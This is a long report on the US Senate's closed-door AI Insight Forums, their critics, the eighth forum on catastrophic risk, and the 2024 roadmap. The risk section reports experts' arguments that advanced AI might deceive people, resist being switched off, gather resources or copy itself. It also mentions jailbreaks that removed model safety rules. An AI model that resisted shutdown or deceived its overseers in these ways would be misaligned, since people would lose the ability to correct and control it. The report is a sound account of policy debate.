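Elizabeth Warren was a vice chair of the Democratic conference and part of Schumer's leadership team. The day before the first forum, she told NBC News that it was "just plain wrong" for technology billionaires to lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked. She thought they wanted to shape regulation to keep dominating the industry. Afterwards she called the meeting a "terrible precedent". Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation* quoted her as saying that she did not understand "why the press has been barred". Warren still attended, and a reporter saw her entering the second forum too.

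Hawley refused to go in and criticized the forum to several reporters that week. Confino cites the *New York Times*, in which Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and regretted that it was not a real, public hearing. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him comparing it to "a giant cocktail party … for Big Tech". He told Raw Story that he would have preferred the executives to testify under oath, but that otherwise "at least it should be open to the public".

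Other Republicans had narrower objections. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who stayed away, said the forum was like trying to solve alcohol-related problems by meeting beer distributors, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). He objected to the guests, so televising the forum would not have satisfied him. John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, mainly thought the forum was a poor use of time. He said committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills, and senators in the audience had "no opportunity to be heard".

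### The June 2023 letter

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, made the fullest early argument for openness in a letter to Schumer on 15 June 2023. Senators had attended their first closed briefing two days earlier, and Schumer had not yet announced the forums.

The two groups supported Schumer's aim of bipartisan legislation but objected to off-the-record meetings on a question of national concern. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," they wrote. They asked Schumer to hold public hearings, release the materials from the briefings, and open future meetings to the public. They argued that any risks senators had identified in AI systems should go on the public record. They also asked him to consider people usually left out of AI policy discussions, particularly those harmed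 by badly designed systems.

Their request was hard to meet in full because one of the three briefings was always going to be classified. The other two were unclassified, as were the forums, which Schumer announced six days after the letter.

Warren and Hawley tended to combine three complaints: that the public could not watch, that companies were overrepresented, and that senators could not ask questions. Each could have been true without the others, and the evidence for them differs.

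### What the public could see

The hosts published a fair amount. Schumer, Rounds and Heinrich released opening statements, and Young released a statement after the first forum. Schumer's office posted the guests' written statements forum by forum, for example in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The roadmap's appendix lists every guest and links to the statements.

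The appendix has 143 guest entries for the second to ninth forums and links to statements for 140 of them. The exceptions are the economist Tyler Cowen at the second forum, Claude Cummings of the Communications Workers of America at the third, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO at the eighth, though Ballantyne did submit a statement for the second. The appendix links to no statements for the first forum. The official record therefore includes statements from nearly every professor, union officer and start-up founder who came to the later forums, but none from Musk, Altman, Pichai or Nadella. A few of the first forum's guests, including Alex Karp of Palantir and Eric Schmidt, submitted statements when they returned for the session on national security.

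Written statements also don't record the discussion. The official documents don't show, for example, that Dominique Harrison ran out of time to answer the bankers at the fourth forum.

The Senate published no transcript or recording of any forum, although a committee must post one after a public hearing. Instead, the working group published a summary of about a paragraph for each forum in May 2024, more than five months after the last forum. These summaries attribute views to "some participants" or "many participants" and name no one. In the summary of the fourth forum, for instance, the group reported that some participants wanted developers to test high-impact systems for civil-rights and safety problems before deploying them. Readers can't tell whether any of the companies present agreed.

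Without a transcript, at least one dispute remains unresolved, over whether every guest at the second forum endorsed $32 billion a year for AI research or only federal funding in general.

The complaint about secrecy is therefore largely right, although the forums did leave some public record. The hosts could have kept cameras out and released a transcript later, which would have addressed most of Rounds's worry about grandstanding. It would have encouraged candour less, since guests would have known that the public would read their words.

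### How much of the room companies had

Technology executives dominated the first forum, but industry's share of the guests fell to about two-fifths over the first six. After the second forum, the actor and director Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 guests so far, the president of the Writers Guild, was an artist, but the seventh included a musician and leaders from unions of actors, film crews and news workers. Capps told Lazzaro that by the end there were "a lot of folks who do real work". At the forum on national security, however, the guest list shifted back towards technology and defence firms.

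Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, objected in May 2024 that companies had "a really dominant presence" at the forums (Tech Policy Press, *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*). Judged by the guest lists, her description fits the first and ninth forums well but the workforce forum poorly.

The objection looks stronger given how few senators attended after the first forum, which drew more than 65. Guests told VentureBeat that about 20 attended at least part of the second. Jason Oxman, a trade-association head who spoke at the fourth, estimated for the Washington Examiner that ten senators came besides the four hosts. Miller listed two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum and five at the ninth. So most of the senators who attended any forum probably heard only the one with the most executives, while the better-balanced sessions mainly reached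 their staff.

One defence of the forums is that companies could already lobby in private. A chief executive can meet a senator alone, with no union leader present and no published guest list, whereas at the fourth forum a labour leader contradicted Clearview's account of facial recognition on the spot. The forums were more open than ordinary lobbying in this respect, but much less open than a hearing, where people outside the room can also check what a witness says. However, the first forum was so valuable to the executives because it gave them two-thirds of the Senate as an audience, which no ordinary office visit does.

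### Questions from senators

The best-documented complaint is about the ban on questions, which is confirmed only for the first forum. There was a practical case for some limit that day. If 65 senators had each taken five minutes, their questions and the answers would have filled almost five and a half of the six hours available. The hosts could still have picked a few senators to ask questions aloud. Lummis told Raw Story that the rule might have been "a nod" to the guests, "so that they would not get challenged".

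Later forums, with perhaps a dozen senators in the room, had no such shortage of time, and guests' recollections suggest senators participated more. Samir Jain told Miller that senators were very interested in which standard of liability to apply to AI companies, and Capps praised the questions at the seventh forum. Neither said outright that the hosts had dropped the rule.

Warren also objected that there was "no interaction" among the senators themselves. To write a bill that can get 60 votes, senators need to know where their colleagues might compromise, and they can't learn that by listening to experts in silence. The hosts expected committees to do that work afterwards.

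### The 2026 argument against closed meetings

Two of CAIDP's leaders, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), renewed the case for openness as Democrats prepared to take back the Senate. They published *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* on 30 November, the day before Senate Democrats voted to keep Schumer as leader. They credited him with recognising early that AI mattered and with seeking Republican support, but called his decision to do much of the work in private "a consequential mistake".

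Marc Rotenberg drew on his experience of testifying before the 9/11 Commission. It held public hearings and kept an open record even on national security, so he and Merve Hickok thought the Senate could surely do the same for AI. The comparison is a good one, but it supports using both public and private sessions, because the commission also interviewed many people in private, including President George W. Bush.

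Hickok and Rotenberg also argued that, without public hearings, the press and the public had little understanding of the AI proposals or of the need to act, and that this helped to stall legislation. They overstated the first point, because Senate committees were holding public hearings on AI during the same months. But the public did miss the discussions that Schumer had put at the centre of his plan, with guests whom few committees could have assembled. Hickok and Rotenberg also cited surveys by the Pew Research Center, in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. That rise is a good reason to let people follow the debate, but it doesn't show that the closed forums kept them uninformed.

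Some senators want a more permanent arrangement. Hickenlooper, who had praised the first forum's cordial tone, asked both candidates for leader in November to consider a select committee devoted to AI. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that it would complement the existing committees while shining a "constant spotlight" on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

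Congress has since returned to questioning at least one of the first forum's guests directly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attended the September 2023 forum, where senators could not ask questions aloud. In December 2026, lawmakers concerned about China's access to advanced chips questioned him at two hearings, one private and one public, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which held one of the hearings.

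## What senators were told about catastrophic risk at the eighth forum

On the morning of 6 December 2023, seventeen guests met the four hosts in a caucus room near the Capitol for the eighth forum, officially titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Senators Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California also came for at least part of the session, and Miller reported a bigger crowd than usual. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later listed the session as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

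Schumer and Young led an hour on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led an hour on remedies. In his opening statement, Schumer said he wanted to discuss the dangers "in concrete and sober terms" without causing panic. He asked whether AI might help someone create a deadly new pathogen. He raised the pros and cons of publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which lets anyone run and alter a copy of the model. He also asked whether other countries would hold back if the United States slowed work on AGI.

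Schumer asked the guests for fresh comparisons because he had heard too often that AI was like fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. They had already submitted written statements of up to five pages, in which they compared AI with uranium, aviation, new medicines, electric motors and particle accelerators. These statements are the fullest record of the arguments, because only a few guests described the discussion to reporters.

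### Thirty seconds for p(doom)

Schumer began by asking every guest to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less, a question that does not appear in his prepared text. A p(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. One guest told Axios that it was "kind of surreal". The answers were "all over the place", and some guests declined to give one. Schumer would not reveal his own number.

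Malo Bourgon put the probability of catastrophe somewhere in the double digits. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He told Miller that he saw little point in refining the figure, because the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) were all "unacceptably high". Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave no figure and likened AGI to other hypothetical, unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole. Several guests said the probability was zero, according to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

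Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are deciding what will happen and are not "just trying to predict the weather". He was right that a single figure combines how dangerous the speaker thinks the technology is with how well they expect governments and companies to handle it. Two guests who agreed about the danger could still give very different numbers if one trusted Congress more. No account suggests that Schumer defined doom or set a date for it.

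Senators still need probabilities, though. A licensing system that delays useful medicines may be justified if it removes a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, but almost certainly isn't if the chance is one in ten million. Schumer would have learned more by asking each guest for two estimates of the risk, one if Congress did nothing and one if it passed the guest's preferred law.

Attendees described "a clear divide" over the extent of the risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Schumer said afterwards that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected. Young wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring the many levels of risk between doomsday and no doomsday. Outside the forum, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two critics of AI hype, discussed Congress's overdue privacy laws and its "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) in part of a podcast episode (*Congressional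 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, 2023).

### How people could lose control

Russell, Bourgon and Yoshua Bengio argued that people could lose control of advanced AI and that Congress should legislate before that happened. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning. He and Russell had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

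In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell said that people usually build AI by choosing an objective and letting the machine find a way to achieve it. If they choose badly, a capable machine will achieve the wrong thing. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. His early example was the social media feed, which companies set up to maximise clicks and which he thought had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies.

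A more intelligent system could do more damage. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the system would have a reason to gather resources, stop people from switching it off and deceive them if necessary. It wouldn't need a body, because it could send email, buy goods online and hire people. Russell thought language models increased the danger, because developers train them to imitate human writing and nobody can tell which human goals the models absorb.

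Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave three ways a system could end up with harmful goals. Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else, an act Bengio wanted to make a crime. Developers could fail to instil the limits they intended, as researchers had shown by finding a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. Training could also go wrong, because developers reward a model for good behaviour and penalise it for bad but can't verify what goals it has learned. The model might come to value the reward for its own sake and then seize control of whatever supplies it.

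Bengio also described a slower loss of control that could happen even if no AI rebelled. Organisations might hand over one decision after another to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and because their competitors are doing the same.

Bourgon was the most pessimistic of the three. Bengio called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", but in *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) thought human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He argued that progress is unlikely to stop at human level, because once researchers automate a skill such as chess, machines usually overtake people quickly and for good. He also argued that because engineers "grow" these systems through training instead of designing them part by part, nobody understands them well enough to direct them. He pointed out that humans have driven many species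 extinct without hostility, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed.

All of this was extrapolation. Bourgon accepted that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, and Bengio accepted that there was "a limit to how confident we can be" about dangers nobody had reproduced in a lab. They wanted to act anyway because underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it. Russell thought it far better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late. That is a good reason to do something, but it doesn't establish how much senators should spend or forbid, and the three men were asking for a great deal.

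### Proof of safety, off-switches and chips

Russell and Bengio wanted the law to make developers prove that their systems are safe, as drug companies must, instead of making regulators prove them dangerous. Bengio wanted that proof before a company fully trained a very powerful model and again before release. Because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do, he proposed that regulators use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which projects to control. He also wanted a regulator to hold a one-way off-switch and decide whether a company could publish a powerful model's weights.

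Russell proposed "red lines" under which a system would have to leave the market at once if it copied itself, broke into other computers, disclosed classified national security information, or defamed a real person. The defamation rule might have removed most existing chatbots from sale, since Russell himself listed defamation among their faults.

Bourgon asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced projects. Until that office existed, companies would test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could halt a project in a national security emergency. He had noticed a gap in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Companies had to report the results of any safety tests they ran, but the wording left it unclear whether they had to run any, and if they didn't, the reporting rule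 gave them a reason not to test.

He also wanted a registry of advanced AI chips, because computing power is the hardest ingredient to obtain and so the easiest to police. He wanted the United States to eventually lead a coalition of countries that pledged not to build smarter-than-human AI, or allow anyone else to, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

### Rules tied to what a model can do

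The two guests from frontier AI companies, Jared Kaplan and Aleksander Mądry, shared some of this worry. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Mądry was OpenAI's head of preparedness. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year, and that members of Anthropic's founding team had shown in 2019 that models improve predictably as they grow. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow. Kaplan thought it might be hard to keep systems safe and steerable once they were nearly as intelligent and as aware of their surroundings as their designers. But he wrote twice that the systems then available were not an imminent concern.

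Kaplan proposed matching precautions to what a model can do. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had published that September, the company assigns its models AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with greater potential for catastrophe require tighter security and stronger evidence of safety. If the company's precautions fall short of what its models require, it has to pause training more powerful ones until the precautions are in place. Kaplan thought this made safety research a way to "unlock" the next model, and he hoped other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top".

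*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) outlined a comparable plan that OpenAI was writing. A team would measure and forecast four dangers: AI that persuades individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously. It would also search for dangers nobody had thought of yet. Mądry wanted to move the debate from hypothetical scenarios to measurements, with thresholds that would trigger changes in how OpenAI developed and released its models.

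This approach lets senators act without settling who is right about p(doom), since the strict levels apply only if models become dangerous. But neither Kaplan nor Mądry asked for a law. Kaplan offered Anthropic's policy as a "prototype and test case" for possible regulation, and Mądry made no request of Congress. Until there is a law, the company designs the tests, judges the results and can change the standard for passing. Bourgon mentioned Anthropic's policy in his statement and doubted that such commitments would hold, because companies had an almost insurmountable financial incentive to keep building more capable models even when the risks were severe.

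Kaplan said Anthropic builds advanced models partly because it believes the most serious safety problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, and researchers can't study those problems without the systems. He acknowledged that building them may also speed up the technology that worries the company. He called this a "difficult trade-off" and offered no rule for resolving it.

### Electric motors and black holes

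Three guests were sceptical of the doomsday warnings: Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Omaar. Ng mainly argued for regulating applications and leaving the underlying technology alone. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car or an armed drone. Governments regulate drones and medical devices, not horsepower, and he thought regulating models by size or computing power was the same mistake as regulating horsepower, since a small model can also give bad medical advice.

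Ng tried to calculate the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. He broke one scenario into steps and put an upper limit on the probability of each:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: under 0.1 per cent.
- Other leading systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: under 1 per cent.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: under 1 per cent.

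The product of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01 is one in ten million. Ng noted that at that rate, this cause would end humanity about once in a billion years.

Ng called the figures hypothetical and the assumptions debatable, and the method is useful because it lets people see exactly where they disagree. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each step were ten times as likely, the total would rise a thousandfold, to one in ten thousand. The multiplication is also valid only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. A system clever enough to plan extinction might be good at hiding, and rival systems trained in similar ways might share its flaw, so the second step could be far more likely than 1 per cent once the first had happened. Ng's estimate covers only one path, and Bengio's gradual handover of decisions doesn't pass through its first step.

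The disagreement about applications is over whether a model can do harm before anyone builds a product with it. Ng considered a model still in a company's data centre "a piece of math". Bengio and Russell feared systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and a rule on medical devices or lending software would not cover a model that did so during testing.

Ng did want some legislation. He asked Congress to place heavier obligations on products with more users, require large platforms to share data with regulators, researchers and journalists, and fund NIST and the Department of Energy to identify realistic disaster scenarios and estimate their likelihood. He also thought fear of an AI catastrophe was already causing harm by discouraging students from careers in AI and distracting Congress from products that were actually risky.

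Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, began with the danger of "AI doomerism" and spent most of the statement defending open-source AI. He argued that thousands of people can inspect open software and find its flaws, while flaws in a closed system may stay hidden for a long time. He also said that university researchers who can't afford to build large models depend on open ones, and that heavy regulation could let China take the lead.

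The software comparison only partly fits AI models. A programmer can read a line of code and see the mistake, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Casado was wrong to say that recent advances had "solved" this black-box problem. At the same forum, Kaplan, whose company was working on the problem, called it "very difficult" and only hoped that it was tractable. Open weights also pose a risk that Casado did not discuss. Bengio reported that removing the safety protections from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, had cost a few hundred dollars, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

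Omaar (2023) was less dismissive. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had discussed the idea in journals, but the collider started up and the disaster did not happen. The comparison shows that experts can take an unfounded fear seriously. But physicists could check that fear against nature, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, and there is no similar record for machines smarter than people.

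Omaar conceded that policymakers had no way to know which experts were right about AGI. She suggested an institute modelled on the one that searches for alien intelligence. It would define AGI, design tests for it, and alert the world if anyone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily. Bourgon thought an alarm raised after AGI had been built would come too late.

### Present harms first

Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, told senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to address the harm AI was already doing to Americans (Data & Society, 2023). Her examples in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) included racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil-rights abuses by police. She called doomsday claims "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She wrote that politicians who acted against nuclear weapons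 had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people, and that no equivalent evidence existed for AI.

Haven wanted Congress to require testing before release, assessments of a system's impact, disclosure of training data, and a human alternative to automated decisions. She also wanted regulators or users to be able to decline to use a system that failed. She was not asking Congress to ignore catastrophic risk, because she argued that these same rules would reveal new dangers as they emerged, and cited researchers who had tested whether AI could design new poisons. That example weakens her charge that doomsday claims are unfalsifiable, because it shows that researchers can test for at least some of the abilities a catastrophe would require.

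Haven and Bourgon disagreed about whether advanced AI needs its own kind of regulation. Haven thought doomsday scenarios lay on a spectrum with other technological risks. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) recalled telling the forum that future general systems were different and that the approach of the last fifty years would not work. Haven's rules would probably catch a dangerous chatbot before its release, but they would do less about a system that became dangerous during training unless Congress also required tests at that stage.

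Haven also questioned the goal of alignment, because a system can perfectly follow its developer's intentions even when they are bad or put profit ahead of the public good. Bengio similarly warned that even a controllable AI would be dangerous in the hands of people seeking economic or military dominance. He proposed democratic control of the most powerful systems, while Haven wanted companies to consult affected communities from a system's design to its retirement.

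Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023) that data sets carry the history of past discrimination, and that programs built on them track people or deny them services in ways that renew the harm. She called this "data trauma" and wanted auditors to look for it with help from the communities concerned. She did not propose a specific law.

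Okezue Bell, the president of the civil-society group Fidutam, said the choice between near-term and long-term risk was a false one. In his *AI Insight Forum Statement*, he wrote that an obsession with existential risk had drawn money and attention away from people fighting algorithmic injustice. He blamed effective altruism, a movement, by then influential in AI safety, that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Yet Fidutam consulted the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, and praised Anthropic's safety work. Bell told Miller that much of the argument was over whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario, and that many guests expected AGI soon.

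### Biological weapons

The most concrete evidence of danger came from Rocco Casagrande, whose company, Gryphon Scientific, tested AI models for their developers. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), he described asking leading models several dozen questions about biological weapons, each at least ten times because the answers varied. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that a study in 2022 would probably have found little risk, and that by the end of 2024 there might be models that could truly help an attacker.

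To test whether a chatbot gives an attacker anything a search engine does not, Gryphon and the research organisation RAND had asked several teams to plan an attack on paper, some with access to a leading model and others with only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but not on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were so few teams, and said nobody had yet run a large enough comparison.

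Alexander Titus of the University of Southern California, who had been the Pentagon's first principal director for biotechnology, thought that AI models should be compared with existing online sources before any broad regulation. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023), he said that every assessment so far had found that models could gather useful information, but that none, to his knowledge, had measured how much they added to what was already online. He warned that excessive restrictions could also cost lives by slowing the search for new drugs. He favoured better screening at the companies that make DNA to order, since a design is harmless until someone produces it. Ng made a similar point about practical difficulty, saying that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal but that winning one is still hard.

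Later evidence supports Casagrande's expectation that the models' knowledge would improve quickly. In testimony to a House panel, Pannu (2025) reported that some language models now outperform expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical know-how and interpreting images as well as facts. This doesn't settle Titus's question, because a knowledge test doesn't measure how much a model helps a person in a laboratory. In 2026, the heads of several AI companies moved towards Titus's remedy by signing an open letter that urged the federal government to make screening of orders for synthetic genetic material mandatory, according to Senator Ossoff's office (*Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*).

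### Regulatory capture and other motives

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for example when large companies back rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Ng accused large companies of stoking fear of AI to win licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially against open-source competitors. Casado also expected the biggest firms to exploit licensing at the expense of start-ups.

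The economic part of this argument is sound. Much of the work of obtaining a licence is the same for a large company and a small one, so it burdens the small one more. Publishers of open models face an additional obstacle because Russell wanted every copy of an open system to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. A company that runs a model on its own servers could comply fairly easily, but people who publish files that anyone can alter could not guarantee compliance. Russell himself said it is "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from open models, and a user could presumably remove the shutdown code as well.

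The charge of regulatory capture poorly explains the motives at this forum. The guests who asked for licences or proof of safety were two professors and the head of a non-profit, and the companies' representatives requested neither in writing. Bengio wanted controls mainly on systems trained with a great deal of computing power, which would spare most start-ups. He also proposed several non-profit AI laboratories, funded by different democracies, so that no single company or government would hold the only advanced system. People at the forum told Miller that the capture theory was quickly shut down, though she did not report who rebutted it or how.

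OpenAI's later lobbying does not clearly support either side. Altman asked senators in May 2023 to regulate the industry. Two years later he urged them to avoid rules that could slow American companies in the race with China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*). If OpenAI had planned to shut out rivals through regulation, it would have had little reason to change course once it was bigger. But the reversal also suggests that its earlier support for rules was not very strong.

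Russell told Miller that the guests who put p(doom) at zero coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest, including people who work for AI companies or invest in them. He was a little surprised that senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. No public list of the answers exists to check his claim against. But Kaplan, who had a stake in the industry, took catastrophe seriously in his statement. Ng saw financial motives on the other side, writing that non-profits raise money by fighting "phantoms" and that some individuals earn speaking fees from alarm. These arguments explain why someone might be biased but don't show that the person is wrong.

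Russell argued more persuasively that sceptics should be able to say how they would keep control of a system more capable than people. Nobody at the forum claimed to know how. Ng could answer that a danger that isn't real needs no solution, so the dispute is again about whether the mechanism Russell described is plausible.

### Schumer's four points of agreement

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four things on which he thought everyone could agree. He said that AI can do both good and harm, that open-source competition might improve safety if the leading developers became more open, that Congress must "create and enforce guardrails" against short-term and long-term risks, and that the federal government should help speed up alignment research.

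The guests' statements don't show a consensus on the third point. Casado thought that open scrutiny made "overbearing regulations" unnecessary, and Ng wanted rules for products but not for models. There was much more support for measuring the risks. Bourgon and Ng, who agreed on little else, both proposed giving NIST more money for this, and Haven, Titus, Kaplan and Mądry all wanted more testing in some form.

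Kaplan and Bourgon differed over what should follow a bad result. Kaplan said the company would pause itself, while Bourgon wanted a government body that could order it to stop. Schumer didn't choose between them. He told Axios that day that work on legislation had begun, but he did not expect Congress to be able to legislate in every area.

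## The May 2024 roadmap: what it asked for

On 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It has no legal force. Four senators wrote it as advice to the Senate's committees, and neither a committee nor the full Senate voted on it. The senators said it covered areas of consensus that deserved bipartisan consideration in that Congress or a later one.

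Schumer told the Senate the same day that "it's the committees that do the legislating" (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). He wanted each committee's chair and senior minority member to use the roadmap as a foundation. After the release he called the chairs together and "urged" them to send bills to the full Senate (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*). A majority leader controls the floor but not the committees, so he could do little more than urge. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the four senators were careful not to tell committees they must adopt these views.

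By then the working group had dropped the idea of a single wide-ranging bill, which Rounds had suggested in 2023. Schumer hoped Congress would pass some AI bills by the end of the year and didn't want the others to delay any that were ready. At an AI conference a week before the release, Young was asked if Congress would pass a big regulatory bill and answered, "Not in the really near term."

### The eight chapters

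The recommendations take up 16 of the roadmap's 31 pages, and most of the rest is an appendix of guest lists and forum summaries. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted more than 80 of them. The first and longest chapter, on innovation, is mostly a list of programmes for Congress to fund.

In the workforce chapter, the working group encouraged employers and developers to consult workers, and proposed retraining incentives and easier immigration for skilled scientists and engineers. It also spoke well of a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how many jobs automation destroys and creates. It left out the unions' main demands at the third forum, which were bargaining rights and proof that workplace systems are safe.

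The chapter on high-impact uses starts from the principle that existing consumer and civil-rights laws apply to AI. The working group wrote that a "black box" may be unacceptable where a law already requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. It encouraged committees to look for gaps in the law and, "if necessary", to place requirements on particular high-risk uses. It also suggested they explore "if and when" companies might have to explain their systems' decisions. In June 2023 Schumer had said that Congress would need to require such explanations.

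In the two-paragraph elections chapter, the working group encouraged better watermarks and asked companies to protect voters from false AI content before the November election, within the limits of free-speech law. It did not call for an election bill, although the Senate Rules Committee voted on three the day the roadmap came out, as Jalonick (2024) reported in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*.

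The group supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" with limits on the data companies collect and rules for data brokers, but it only asked committees to consider whether new liability standards were needed. It did not mention Section 230, which had taken up much of the second hour of the sixth forum.

The chapter on transparency and copyright puts off most of the questions that actors, studios and news publishers had argued about. Committees were to consider whether developers should disclose their training data, and whether performers need legal protection for their voice and likeness. They were to read forthcoming reports from the Copyright Office and the patent office before deciding anything on copyright. The last two chapters cover AI risks and national security.

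### Thirty-two billion dollars a year

In June 2023 Schumer left open whether the AI industry needed federal money. In May 2024 the working group wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, much of it on research. It encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, to reach that level "as soon as possible" through the regular budget, and wanted an emergency spending bill to fill the gap until then.

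Guests at the second forum had already discussed this figure, which comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission wanted Congress to double AI research spending outside defence every year, starting from about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 (NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*). A federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* has the steps:

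- $2 billion in fiscal 2022
- $4 billion in 2023
- $8 billion in 2024
- $16 billion in 2025
- $32 billion in 2026

The $32 billion figure is $1 billion doubled five times. The commission did not calculate it from the cost of particular projects, and it called all its figures initial estimates. It defended the scale by saying that $32 billion would bring AI research close to federal spending on biomedical research. It put the National Institutes of Health's 2020 budget at about $41 billion. The commission also argued that companies were setting the direction of the field and concentrating on machine learning, while professors were leaving universities for industry and government funding was too small to support other approaches.

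Congress never followed this path. NITRD, the federal programme that totals agencies' spending on computing research, reported $3.1 billion of AI research spending outside defence in fiscal 2023, not far below the amount the commission recommended for that year. For 2024 Congress provided just under $3 billion, compared with the recommended $8 billion. To meet the original timetable, it would have had to increase the budget more than tenfold in two years. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* later put the 2025 figure at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the amount recommended for that year.

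The working group turned to emergency money because Congress had capped ordinary spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, as Ambrose (2024) explained in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*. Spending that Congress designates as an emergency doesn't count against such caps. Schumer had also used emergency spending for the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022.

Accounts of the sum differed. The roadmap gives it as $32 billion "per year". Schumer told the Senate that the group recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment, and Jalonick reported at least $32 billion over three years. That would be less than $11 billion a year, a third of the commission's target. The roadmap sets an annual target but does not specify the size of the emergency bill. Filling the whole gap for one year would have taken about $29 billion.

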